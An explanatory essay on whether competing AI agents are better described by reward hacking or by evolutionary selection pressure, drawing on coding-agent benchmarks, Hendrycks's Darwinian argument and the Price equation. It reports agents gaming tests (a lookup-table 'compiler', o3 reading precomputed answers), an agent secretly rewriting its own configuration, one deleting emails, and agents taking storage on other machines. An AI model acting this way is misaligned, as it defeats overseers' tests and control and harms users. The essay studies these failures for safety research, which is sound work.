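# Reward hacking or selection pressure: how to describe the risk from competing AI agents

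## What do reward hacking and selection pressure mean?

Reward hacking is a common failure in which an AI system scores highly on a measure of success while doing worse at what people wanted the measure to capture. Selection pressure, a term from evolutionary biology, is a systematic link between having a trait and being copied or kept. Where such a link exists, the trait tends to spread, whether or not anybody wants it to. Safety researchers have long used reward hacking to explain how a single AI system goes wrong. Some writers think selection pressure explains more once many AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser) compete to be used and copied.

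Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, proposed describing the danger in Darwinian terms. He argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems and favour selfish ones. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that people still decide which AI systems get built and copied, much as livestock breeders decide which animals reproduce.

### Reward hacking

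In much of modern AI training, the system produces an output, a procedure gives it a numerical score called the *reward*, and the training process adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Most of what people want from an AI system is hard to score directly, so they score something related, called a *proxy*. The *true objective* is what they want the proxy to capture. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the usual proxies: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and unit tests (small automatic checks on a piece of code) for software that works.

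In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build thirty pieces of software from written descriptions. The agents could see one set of tests and run their code against it repeatedly. The researchers hid a second set, which combined features that the visible tests checked one at a time. These hidden tests added no new requirements, so a program that met the description would pass both sets. One task was to build a C compiler, a program that translates code written in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run.

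Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the test programs it could see through an existing C compiler on the same machine and stored each program's output in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" then computed a short fingerprint of any incoming program, looked it up in the table, and emitted instructions to print the stored output, without translating any of the program's code. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

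The visible tests are the proxy, and a working compiler is the true objective. The developer is the *overseer*, meaning the person or institution that sets the measure, judges behaviour by it and can correct the system. Zhao and colleagues point out that agents now write more code than any developer can read, so the overseer sees little besides the test results.

The same run also produced a real compiler, 7,900 lines long, that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. But the run's search program favoured whichever candidate did best on the visible tests, so it picked the lookup table. This is an unusually clear case because the two candidates can be compared directly, and the one with the higher visible-test score is plainly worse at the job.

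Many of the other cases are less clear. On a database task, agents wrote separate code for each type of query without making the parts work together. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this gap as reward hacking too, though they say that the agent was not deliberately exploiting anything and that deliberate exploits were rare across their runs. One could as easily call the program unfinished and say that its visible test score overstated how well it worked.

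Reward hacking does not require intent. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which o3, an OpenAI model, had to write a fast piece of numerical code. Its program instead found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, and returned that. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, then asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. METR also applies the term to older game-playing systems that stumbled on high-scoring loopholes, though these had no notion of anyone's intention. It acknowledges that it uses the term loosely, because its tests give no reward. The model presumably learned to cheat during training, when there was a reward.

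Overseers' ability to correct such behaviour varies considerably. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests so that they contradicted the written task, told the agents that the written task took priority, and counted every pass as cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks. On another set, a stricter instruction to stop and report any faulty test cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. By contrast, o3 still cheated in a majority of runs after METR asked it not to, though METR did only twenty runs for each wording. In all these cases, somebody could still notice the failure, say what they had wanted instead, and change the tests or the instructions.

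### Selection pressure

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. As Boudry and Friederich set them out, individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differences in fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in the respects that matter (inheritance). Wherever all three *Lewontin conditions* hold, evolution by natural selection follows. They don't require genes or even living things. Biologists use the Price equation to describe how a trait's frequency changes under such conditions, and it applies outside biology too.

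Variation is the easiest condition for AI agents to meet. Developers can *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on new examples for a particular purpose. A bank and a games studio that start from the same model can end up with agents that behave quite differently. Each can then add its own instructions and tools, which creates more variation without changing the model.

AI models can inherit traits in several ways. The simplest is copying, since a trained model is a file and a copy behaves like the original. A trait can also pass from one model to the next through training data. Rogero retells a case that OpenAI disclosed in April 2026. The company had built a scoring model meant to give its AI a "nerdy" personality, and answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures happened to score higher. Models trained on that score learned to mention goblins, and when OpenAI used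 their outputs to fine-tune new models, those picked up the habit too. The case involves both ideas in this debate, because the habit began as a quirk of the scoring model, which was a proxy for the intended personality, and later models inherited it.

Agents can also inherit behaviour from one another by imitation, without training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents examples of code written by a model that had learned to cheat on tests. Some of the agents adopted the trick in their own work, while others barely did. In several chains of agents, where each agent learned from the previous one's code, the trick survived after the original cheater had left. Hu and colleagues also found that software for assigning tasks could come to favour the cheating agents. This experiment comes close to meeting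 all three Lewontin conditions, although the researchers built the setting and the tests themselves.

The remaining condition is a difference in *fitness*, the rate at which a variant persists or is copied relative to others in the same population. A commercial AI agent's fitness depends mostly on adoption. Suppose firms use two versions of a customer-service agent in equal numbers. The careful version asks a person to confirm each refund, and the quick version doesn't. Firms like both but slightly prefer the quick one, so each month the number of quick agents grows by 10% and the number of careful ones by 5%. The quick version makes up about 64% of the population after one year, 75% after two, and 90% after four. This happens even though the number of careful agents grows every month and nobody decides that agents in general should stop asking for confirmation.

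That is selection pressure against asking for confirmation, provided the link is systematic. If the quick version had spread only because its seller won one very large contract, that would have been luck, and we would not expect the same result next time.

Selection therefore concerns populations over time, which we can follow through *lineages*. A lineage is a chain of systems in which each inherits traits from an earlier one by copying, fine-tuning or imitation. For example, a base model, a bank's fine-tuned version of it, and a later model trained on that version's outputs form one lineage. A lineage can change without any member changing its behaviour, as in the refund example, where each agent behaves as it did when a firm installed it.

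Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may satisfy the Lewontin conditions, but deny that much follows from this. They regard the conditions as a bare minimum, which different populations can meet to very different degrees. They also doubt that AI lineages resemble the textbook case, in which traits pass from parent to offspring and the lineages branch like a tree. AI developers constantly borrow from one another, so the branches tangle and natural selection becomes somewhat weaker. The imitation that Hu and colleagues observed counts as inheritance, but it is this kind of borrowing rather than transmission from parent to offspring.

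### Three situations

People use terms like "competition" and "survival of the fittest" for settings that have little in common. Three of these settings need to be kept separate because they differ in who decides which systems continue.

In the simplest case, a developer trains one system on a score. The developer may generate many candidates, as in the compiler run, where a search program compared them and chose one. This is selection in a thin sense, but an identifiable overseer had set one measure for every candidate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company hosting AI models and benchmarks, in July 2026 also fit this case best. According to Rogero, these were OpenAI models apparently seeking to cheat on tests they had been assigned. They fit because, however far they strayed, there was still a test and a company that could explain its purpose.

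A market is different because people choose the agents, but nobody chooses for everyone. One firm picks an agent for its price, another for an impressive demonstration, and a third because its rivals use it. Each buyer has a kind of proxy and can drop an agent that disappoints, but no buyer can set or correct the measure for the whole population. A firm that goes back to the careful refund agent changes its own refunds but not its competitors' agents. Developers face the same limit with open-weight models, whose files anyone may download and modify, because retraining the original doesn't change the copies other people already have.

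Finally, AI systems might copy themselves without anyone choosing which ones spread. Variants that found computers to run on and avoided deletion would become more common. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that small programs have done this inside sealed simulations, but he maintains that the evolution of AI has so far stayed entirely under human control. He thinks it plausible that self-copying AI systems will get loose at some point, either by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose.

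In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a related distinction between two kinds of scenario: "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria of fitness and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Training on a score is a breeder scenario, and self-copying is an ecosystem scenario. People disagree about the market. Müller and colleagues think that easy copying and many different users make it look more like an ecosystem, whereas Boudry sees many breeders who happen not to coordinate. Treating the market as a separate case avoids settling that dispute by definition.

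The term "reward hacking" requires a measure that somebody set and a purpose the measure was supposed to serve, so it is not clear that it describes what goes wrong in a market of AI agents or among agents that copy themselves. The compiler case has both. In the refund example, each firm has its reasons for buying, but nobody was measuring anything on which the industry-wide loss of human confirmation would count as a good or bad score. An agent that spreads by copying itself has no test to pass, unless its number of copies counts as a score, and nobody chose that number as a proxy for anything. Boudry thinks the familiar vocabulary is adequate for the market. If AI products come to exploit the people who select them, he regards that as an extension of existing worries about addiction and reward hacking, with human purposes such as profit still behind it. He and Friederich agree with Hendrycks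 that systems that reproduce without human supervision would pose a grave Darwinian danger.

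## Can agents hack a reward when nobody has set one?

Whether reward hacking can describe agents that merely persist or vanish depends on what the term requires. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give the most exact account in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, with what they call the first formal definition. They compare *policies*, which are rules for what an agent does in each situation, and score each one by its *expected return*, the total reward an agent can expect to collect by following it.

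Take two reward functions, and write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under each. The pair is *hackable* on a given set of policies, in a given environment, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the return on one reward function and lowers it on the other. If no switch does this, the pair of reward functions is unhackable. The compiler case fits well because switching from the real compiler to the lookup table raised the pass rate on the visible tests and lowered it on the hidden ones.

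Skalse and colleagues also give a simpler example, a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. That reward is therefore a hackable proxy for what the owner values. If the robot earns equal reward for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, even though cleaning the kitchen earns nothing. An unhackable proxy can leave work undone, but it never scores a worse result above a better one.

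Unhackable pairs are rare. If an agent may follow any policy, including ones that act at random, a pair is unhackable only when both functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof is short for agents that can flip a weighted coin at the outset and remember the result. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best policy and the worst. The coin lets an agent mix the two in any proportion, such as a 30% chance of following the best policy and a 70% chance of following the worst. Suppose another policy does as well as this 30% mix on the proxy, but as well as a 70% mix on the true reward. The pair is then hackable, because a 50% mix scores higher than that policy on the proxy and lower on the true reward. The pair is unhackable only if every policy matches the same mix on both functions, which means the functions rank all policies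 identically. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't help, but restricting it to a finite list of policies does.

So the condition for hackability is easy to meet, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair may never lead to actual hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, uses a stricter definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy. This is closer to how people use the term, but it still requires both a proxy and a true reward.

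For agents that persist or vanish, a number that nobody set can take the place of the proxy reward in the mathematics. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) treats the probability of surviving over many steps as the quantity to maximise. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models the selection of AI agents with a "reward frequency", which records how often each action earns a reward in each situation, but not who evaluates the agent or by what criteria. This measure covers both a customer who gives the next job to the agent that completed the last one and a platform that cuts off an agent for breaking a rule.

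It is harder to say what the other function should be. If we chose human welfare, the pair would almost certainly be hackable by the theorem above, but that isn't enough to show reward hacking. The growth of bacteria in a hospital and the health of its patients are also a hackable pair, and nobody says that the bacteria are hacking a reward. The definition is symmetric, so it still holds when the two functions are swapped and doesn't determine which one is the proxy. In ordinary cases we know which is the proxy because the overseer chose it for a purpose, such as choosing the tests in order to get a working compiler, but nobody chose bacterial growth as a measure of health.

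### The argument for replacing the term

This missing relation is the core of the case for describing the danger differently. No single author sets out the whole case, but we can assemble it from several:

1. Reward hacking means scoring highly on a proxy while doing worse at the true objective.
2. A measure is a proxy only if somebody uses it to stand for something else they want.
3. In some populations of AI agents, what continues depends on persisting or being copied, and nobody uses persistence or copying to stand for anything.
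4. In those populations, therefore, no behaviour counts as reward hacking, however harmful it is.
5. Agents in those populations can still come to harm people, because traits that help agents persist will spread whether or not they are good for anyone else.
6. So we should describe the danger in those populations as selection pressure.

The conclusion doesn't apply when people select by a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats choosing among candidates as a route to reward hacking, alongside changing a model's weights. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) reports that researchers who breed programs also have many stories of reward hacking. The "fitness" they talk about maximising is a score that a programmer wrote, not the rate at which variants get copied.

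Biology gives some reason to doubt premise 2. Peacocks' tails are so large that they put the birds at risk from predators. *Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?*, a forum post, describes such ornaments as the result of evolution "hacking" a proxy, with selection exaggerating an easily seen feature that had stood in for some useful trait. Nobody designed that proxy. Simulated agents can also have rewards that nobody designed. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, the rewards that guide an agent's learning evolve along with the agents. So in a sense, an agent can hack a reward that nobody set, by satisfying an evolved drive without getting whatever the drive evolved to secure.

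But that sense does little to identify danger, because people who use contraception are doing the same thing. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that nearly everything of moral worth comes from humans going beyond evolution's pressure to survive and reproduce. If "reward hacking" included everything that goes beyond that pressure, it would include much of what people value most.

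Ecoffet and colleagues study open-ended search, which keeps producing new behaviour without aiming at a fixed result. Their work also bears on premise 3. They distinguish between the *ideal objective* (what the experimenter hopes for, including safety), the *explicit incentives* (the pressures that drive the search) and the *agent incentives* (the drives that the resulting agents acquire). In ordinary training, the explicit incentive follows almost directly from the ideal objective. For example, a researcher who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is closer to a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. An experimenter who hopes for intelligence might set up a world in which organisms only have to survive and reproduce, because those conditions once produced human intelligence.

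This shows that the link between a measure and a purpose can become very indirect, which is a weaker claim than premise 3. An experimenter still has an ideal objective. Ecoffet and colleagues still use the term "reward hacking" for a robot vacuum that is rewarded for collecting dirt, punctures its bag, and collects the same dirt repeatedly.

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) define an open-ended system by how well an observer can predict what it produces. However much the observer has seen, some later product will be harder to predict, but seeing more always improves the observer's predictions. Such a system does not optimise a fixed, explicit objective, so they think alignment cannot mean matching its behaviour to a predefined reward. They would instead look at how the process itself encodes and changes values.

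But their analysis still uses an objective to judge the system, even though the system itself no longer has one. They assign each future product $A$ a harm $h(A) \geq 0$, and call it acceptably safe if its expected harm, given what the observer knows so far, is at most a threshold $\epsilon$. They measure alignment similarly, and acknowledge that this measure doesn't follow from their definition of open-endedness, because it also needs a notion of human values.

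Their examples are also weaker than their theory. OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, began deleting a user's emails after losing an earlier instruction to confirm before acting. The user had said what they wanted, so no objective was missing. In a better example, an OpenClaw agent reportedly set up a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed only two weeks later. The agent was changing the rules meant to guide it, but even this agent presumably had an owner who could say they hadn't wanted that.

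Support for premise 5 comes mainly from Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). In an appendix, he contrasts his "evolutionary" view with a group of earlier beliefs that he calls the "unreliable training causes misalignment" view. These are the contrasts that matter most here:

| Unreliable training | Evolutionary |
|---|---|
| An advanced AI agent is like an optimiser | Advanced AI agents are like living things |
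| AI systems will intend to disempower people | AI systems can be selfish with or without intent |
| Only the system in the top laboratory matters | Many AI agents act in the world at once |
| A fanatical optimiser destroys humanity | Evolutionary forces erode humanity |
| Any misalignment ends in doom | Some misalignment is inevitable |
| One airtight solution "solves" alignment | Various social and technical measures reduce the risk |

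Hendrycks complains that the earlier accounts rely on fragile mechanisms, such as the common assumption that a flaw in training makes an AI value the means to a goal as though it were the goal. Selection needs no such flaw, because it follows from the Lewontin conditions, and he concludes that the risk is now a question of degree. This conclusion is too quick. Dogs also meet the conditions, which ensure that some traits will spread but not that those traits will be bad for people.

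The table also does not quite contrast reward hacking with selection, because its left-hand column mostly describes a single powerful system with a bad goal. That description does not fit the lookup-table compiler, which was not powerful and had no goal. Elsewhere in the same work, Hendrycks discusses familiar cases of systems gaming a measure, such as a boat-racing program that circled endlessly to hit the same three targets, and says that selection pressure can favour such behaviour. He therefore treats reward hacking as one of the things selection can produce.

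Hendrycks adds a set of harms that don't require a misleading score. He calls a system selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information, often at others' expense, whatever it intends. His examples include AI systems that automate a task and leave people jobless, and AI systems that help create useful infrastructure which grows so complicated that only AI can run it. These systems may have done exactly what their owners asked. Hendrycks thinks that adjusting a training objective won't readily fix problems like growing dependence, and the term "reward hacking" doesn't seem to cover them. But "selfish" is a very broad label, since it covers both an AI that does a job well for a satisfied owner and one that deceives its owner.

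### An experiment with survival as the signal

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim than premise 4. They say that selecting agents only by survival makes optimising a proxy impossible and reward hacking unstable. An agent that exploits the reward in a way that doesn't help it survive uses up the resource it needs to continue, so they expect such exploits to die out.

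They built a training system on this idea and ran it on three copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight language model. Each copy worked in a simulated network of Linux machines with realistic files, permissions and passwords, and had standing instructions to discover and free up storage space for future backups. In each run, the model explored the network, listed strategies for gaining space and wrote code to carry them out, with up to three attempts to repair code that failed. The researchers kept a run as training data only if it produced a net gain in storage. After each batch of about 4,500 examples, they fine-tuned the model, replaced the old version with the new one and began again, up to version 13. Storage stands in for food because more space allows more backups, which help an agent's data to last.

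The three lineages, Terese, Miri and Katalin, differed in which batches they learned from. The researchers describe Katalin's "best" batches in one place as those with the most space freed and in another as those with the most working code. Each percentage is the share of available storage that a version freed while generating training data.

| Lineage | Trained on | Version 1 | Version 5 | Version 11 | Version 13 |
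|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terese | All earlier batches | 2.5% | 13.4% | 18.9% | 16.9% |
| Miri | The latest three | 3.4% | 6.7% | 8.4% | 12.0% |
| Katalin | The best three | 4.5% | 13.2% | 13.9% | 4.5% |

The models clearly learned something. On Windows-based machines, Terese's final version freed 15.7% of the space, compared with 3.6% for the original model. Scores on HumanEval, a standard programming test, fell only slightly, from 77.6% to between 74% and 76%. Comparisons between the lineages are much less reliable, because each method had only one lineage. All three trained in the same way up to version 5, yet by then Terese and Katalin were already freeing about twice as much space as Miri, so chance alone can produce a twofold gap.

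None of this tests the claim about reward hacking. Dodgson and colleagues had no comparison group trained on an ordinary score, and no independent measure of whether the freed space benefited anyone. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the claim is trivially true. Dodgson and colleagues say they have merged reward and persistence into a single function, which leaves no separate true objective for the reward to be a proxy for. No function is hackable with respect to itself, because no change of policy can both raise and lower the same number.

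It is also doubtful that survival drove selection, since the researchers' procedure determined which data to keep and when to replace a model. Katalin's version 12 freed less than half as much space as version 11, and the researchers built version 13 anyway. The argument that exploits eliminate themselves depends on agents having to live with the damage they cause. These agents didn't have to, because the system generated a new simulated network whenever a model's exploration left the old one too broken to use.

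One result looks like a proxy going wrong. From version 6 onwards, none of the code that Terese and Katalin wrote during the training runs worked at the first attempt, although well over half of it eventually ran. Dodgson and colleagues think the models had learned to fail deliberately and use the error messages to explore. But the training procedure may simply have taught the models to write code that fails first. Every response in a successful run received equal credit, including the failed attempts, and runs with failed attempts supplied more responses than runs without them. If so, the procedure rewarded something its designers had not intended, even though they had built the system to have no proxy.

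### Human interests and builders' purposes

Even if nobody has set a measure for a population of agents, the agents can still damage people's interests. One might object that reward hacking requires nothing more, because if we treat human interests as the true objective, the agents are doing well on one function and badly on the other. In the storage experiment, for example, the agents gained by taking over space on other machines, so a high score on a hospital's network would mean a serious attack. The researchers made the agents work out how to reach the other machines partly to see how long the model would take to stop refusing to write potentially destructive code.

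The best reply is that the harm is real (premise 5) but isn't hacking. In the compiler case, the developer can fix the tests. Agents that spread by copying themselves have no such measure to fix, so people would have to change whatever lets those agents spread.

This reply succeeds, but anyone who makes it must drop the suggestion that a system is safer for having no proxy. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), by Hughes and colleagues, supplies the definition that Sheth and colleagues use, and it treats solving the safety problems as a minimum specification for any open-ended system we would want to build. People can hold a system to a specification even if the system has no objective. It is harder to decide whose interests the specification should reflect. A developer who wants a compiler can decide that alone, but a population of agents may affect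 millions of people who want different things, so its failure criterion can't come from a single overseer's purpose.

A different objection, to premise 3, is that people rarely build a survival environment for no reason. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence*, recast Atari games and robot-control tasks as natural selection, "without any notion of reward or objectives", to see whether survival alone could produce intelligence. They report that this produced complex and creative behaviour. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes a Harvard project in which simple agents change only through mutation, again without a stated objective. But a researcher who uses survival to get intelligence has made survival a proxy for intelligence, and it can fail like any other proxy. If the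 agents survived by hiding in a corner, the researcher could fairly call that reward hacking.

The objection rules out most of the proposed examples of selection without a measure, including the storage experiment. The remaining possibility is that a builder's purpose ends while the selection continues, for example because the builder loses interest, goes bankrupt or loses track of the copies. Survival was the builder's proxy only while the builder was using it to get something. After that, the same agents continue to persist or vanish, and premise 3 becomes true of them.

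The right description therefore depends partly on facts about people. We would describe two identical populations of agents differently if one were supervised and the other abandoned. This distinction is reasonable for safety purposes because someone supervising a population can still notice that survival no longer produces what they wanted and change the environment.

Dodgson and colleagues mention a variant in which agents earn money instead of storage and spend it on more storage and computing power. This would make it easier for the builders' purpose to lapse, because an agent that covered its own costs could keep running after they had stopped wanting anything from it. It would still need customers, however, and each would be paying for something, so the customers' various purposes would replace the builders' single one.

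## How does selection differ from optimising a reward?

Unlike selection, reward hacking requires somebody to set a measure. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, is a good starting point for asking whether the two processes also work differently in other ways, because it describes how the average of any trait changes in any population, whatever the cause.

### The Price equation

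Suppose we give each agent in a population a number $z$ for some trait. It could be the share of refunds that an agent refers to a person. It could also be 1 for every agent that breaks a certain rule and 0 for every agent that keeps it, in which case the average of $z$ is the share of rule-breakers. Let $w$ be an agent's *relative fitness*: the number of copies of it that exist one round later, counting the agent itself if it is still running, divided by the population's average. Then

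$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

The left-hand side is the change in the average trait over one round.

The *selection term*, $\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$, is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no such tendency.

The *transmission term*, $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$, averages the trait difference $\Delta z$ between each agent's copies and the agent itself, weighted by the number of copies it leaves. It covers any change to the trait that doesn't alter the number of copies, such as fine-tuning, imitation, or an owner rewriting an agent's instructions.

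The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank derives the equation in a few lines in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025). The average can change because the shares of the different types change or because the types themselves change, and the equation adds these two contributions. It is therefore true by definition. We also can't use it to predict anything until we know the fitnesses, which Frank defines as whatever growth actually occurred.

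Covariance is easy to mistake for selection. *Price's equation made clear* points out that every kind of selection can appear as a covariance, but a covariance can also arise without it. For example, if an agent with some trait wins a single lucky contract, that trait can covary with growth for one round without any selection pressure.

### Rule-breakers in a growing population

In an invented population of 10,000 agents, 100 break a rule against sending customers' data to outside services and 9,900 keep it. The rule-breakers are a little cheaper to run, so their number grows by 5% each round, while the number of rule-keepers stays the same. Every copy behaves like its original, so the transmission term is zero.

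After one round there are 105 rule-breakers among 10,005 agents. The average agent has left 1.0005 copies, so a rule-breaker's relative fitness is $1.05/1.0005 \approx 1.0495$. When a trait is always 0 or 1, the selection term is the share $p$ of agents with the trait, multiplied by the amount by which their relative fitness exceeds 1:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = p\,(w_{\text{break}} - 1) \approx 0.01 \times 0.0495 \approx 0.0005.$$

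The share of rule-breakers therefore rises from 1% to about 1.05%.

The ratio of rule-breakers to rule-keepers starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 5% a round. Rule-breakers therefore reach half the population when $1.05^t = 99$, which gives $t = \ln 99 / \ln 1.05 \approx 94$ rounds.

| Rounds elapsed | Rule-breaking agents | Rule-keeping agents | Share breaking the rule | Gain in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
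| 0 | 100 | 9,900 | 1.0% | 0.05 points |
| 50 | 1,147 | 9,900 | 10.4% | 0.46 points |
| 94 | 9,813 | 9,900 | 49.8% | 1.22 points |
| 188 | about 963,000 | 9,900 | 99.0% | 0.05 points |

Although the 5% advantage stays constant, the population changes slowly when one type is rare and fastest when the two types are equally common. Somebody who checked after ten rounds would find 1.6% of agents breaking the rule and might reasonably conclude that little was happening.

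Rule-breakers can gain share even if the population doesn't grow. If the market had room for only 10,000 agents, the percentages would be the same, but rule-breakers would replace rule-keepers instead of joining them. The percentages depend only on the difference in growth rates, so an audit that shut down about one rule-breaker in twenty each round would roughly cancel the advantage.

The transmission term can matter more than selection. Suppose one rule-keeping agent in a thousand also picks up the rule-breaking habit each round, perhaps because its owner fine-tunes it on a rule-breaker's outputs. In the first round, this adds about 0.1 percentage points to the share of rule-breakers, twice as much as selection does. An observer who saw only the rising share might blame competition when imitation caused most of the rise. The goblin habit at OpenAI spread to later models this way, through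 training data.

### Both descriptions in one notation

We can now write reward hacking and selection pressure in the same terms. None of the works cited here makes this comparison, so it should be read as our own. Let $v$ be something people value in an agent, such as how well its software works or whether it keeps a rule. If copies resemble their originals, then

$$\Delta \bar{v} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, v).$$

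What people value declines, on average, whenever it covaries negatively with whatever is favoured ($w$). This holds whether $w$ comes from a developer's scoring program or from a market.

In one example of reward hacking, Codex's lookup table passed 97% of visible tests and 0% of hidden ones, while its real compiler passed 53% and 43%. If a developer starts with equal numbers of each and copies them in proportion to their visible scores, their relative fitnesses are 1.29 for the lookup table and 0.71 for the real compiler, and the average hidden score falls from 21.5% to 15.2%. If the developer keeps only the top scorer, as the search program in that run did, the average hidden score falls to zero.

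In the population with rule-breakers, let $v$ be 1 for agents that keep the rule and 0 for agents that break it. The average of $v$ is then the share of agents that keep the rule, and it falls by 0.05 percentage points in the first round for the same mathematical reason.

In the compiler example, relative fitness $w$ comes from the developer's tests. If the developer adds a test that the lookup table fails, $w$ changes at once for both programs. In the market, $w$ only summarises many past purchases. A regulator has no such tests to edit, but might make rule-breaking expensive.

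The notation averages over agents, so it can miss harms that depend on how many agents there are. In the growing population, for example, the number of agents that break the rule rises nearly a hundredfold by round 94, while the share that follow it only halves. The notation also omits harms that aren't traits of any agent, such as people forgetting how to do a job.

Negative covariance is also a stricter condition than hackability as Skalse and colleagues define it, which requires only one pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. If one of a developer's hundred candidate programs is a lookup table, choosing by test score may still improve the average candidate, because most programs that pass more tests are better.

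That can change when the developer chooses more stringently. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses *Goodhart's law*, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Let $G$ be the true goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal. If extreme values of $\xi$ are sufficiently more common than extreme values of $G$, the highest proxy scores come mostly from $\xi$. The correlation between the proxy and the goal among top scorers can then fall to zero, which makes further optimisation useless, or become negative, which makes it harmful. So a proxy may work well for rejecting the worst half of candidates but fail badly for picking the best one.

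Something similar can happen in evolution. In *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025), Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues model individuals that inherit a genetic value but express it with noise. In each generation, the $K$ individuals out of $N$ with the highest expressed values become the parents of the next. Making $K$ smaller speeds up genetic improvement only up to a point. If $K$ is smaller still, the parents are mostly lucky individuals, the best genotypes disappear, and improvement slows.

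Talyigás and colleagues call this Goodhart's law, with the expressed value as the proxy and the genetic value as the target. Their result resembles reward hacking but is milder. The genetic value still improves, only more slowly, whereas the developer who keeps the lookup table ends up with a worse compiler. In a wild population, nobody intended the genetic value to increase, so "target" fits better when the model describes a breeder, which is another interpretation they offer.

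### The case that training is selection

So far we have treated training and selection as different processes that happen to share an equation. One could go further and say that training is selection, in which behaviours inside a model take the place of organisms in a population.

The mathematics behind this is the *replicator dynamics*, the standard model of how competing types change in frequency. If type $i$ has share $x_i$ and fitness $f_i$, and $\bar{f}$ is the average fitness, then

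$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f}),$$

where $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate at which the share changes. Types that do better than average become more common, and types that do worse become rarer.

Börgers and Sarin (1997) showed in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* that a simple kind of learning approaches the same equation. An agent has a probability of choosing each action and receives a payoff $u$ between 0 and 1 for its choice. After each choice, it moves the probability of the chosen action a fraction $\alpha u$ of the way towards 1 and reduces the others in proportion.

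Suppose the agent takes a shortcut 20% of the time and does the work honestly otherwise. The shortcut pays 0.9, honest work pays 0.6, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the agent takes the shortcut, its probability of doing so again rises to 27.2%. If it works honestly, that probability falls to 18.8%. Averaging over what it might do gives

$$0.2 \times 27.2\% + 0.8 \times 18.8\% = 20.48\%.$$

The average payoff is 0.66, and the replicator formula gives the same increase, $0.1 \times 0.2 \times (0.9 - 0.66) = 0.0048$. The probability of an action inside one agent changes in the same way as the share of a type in a population.

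Modern training methods come close to this. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) cites a formal proof connecting the replicator dynamics to softmax policy gradient, a standard way of adjusting an agent's action probabilities. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse GRPO, a common method for training language models on tasks with checkable answers, and compare it directly to natural selection. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

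Their main result concerns imperfect graders. Let $J$ be the probability that the grader accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, then

$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $\sigma(p)$ is the spread of the grader's scores. A grader that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has $J = 0.5$, and wrong answers die out, although more slowly than with a perfect grader. One that accepts 60% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones has $J = -0.1$, and wrong answers take over.

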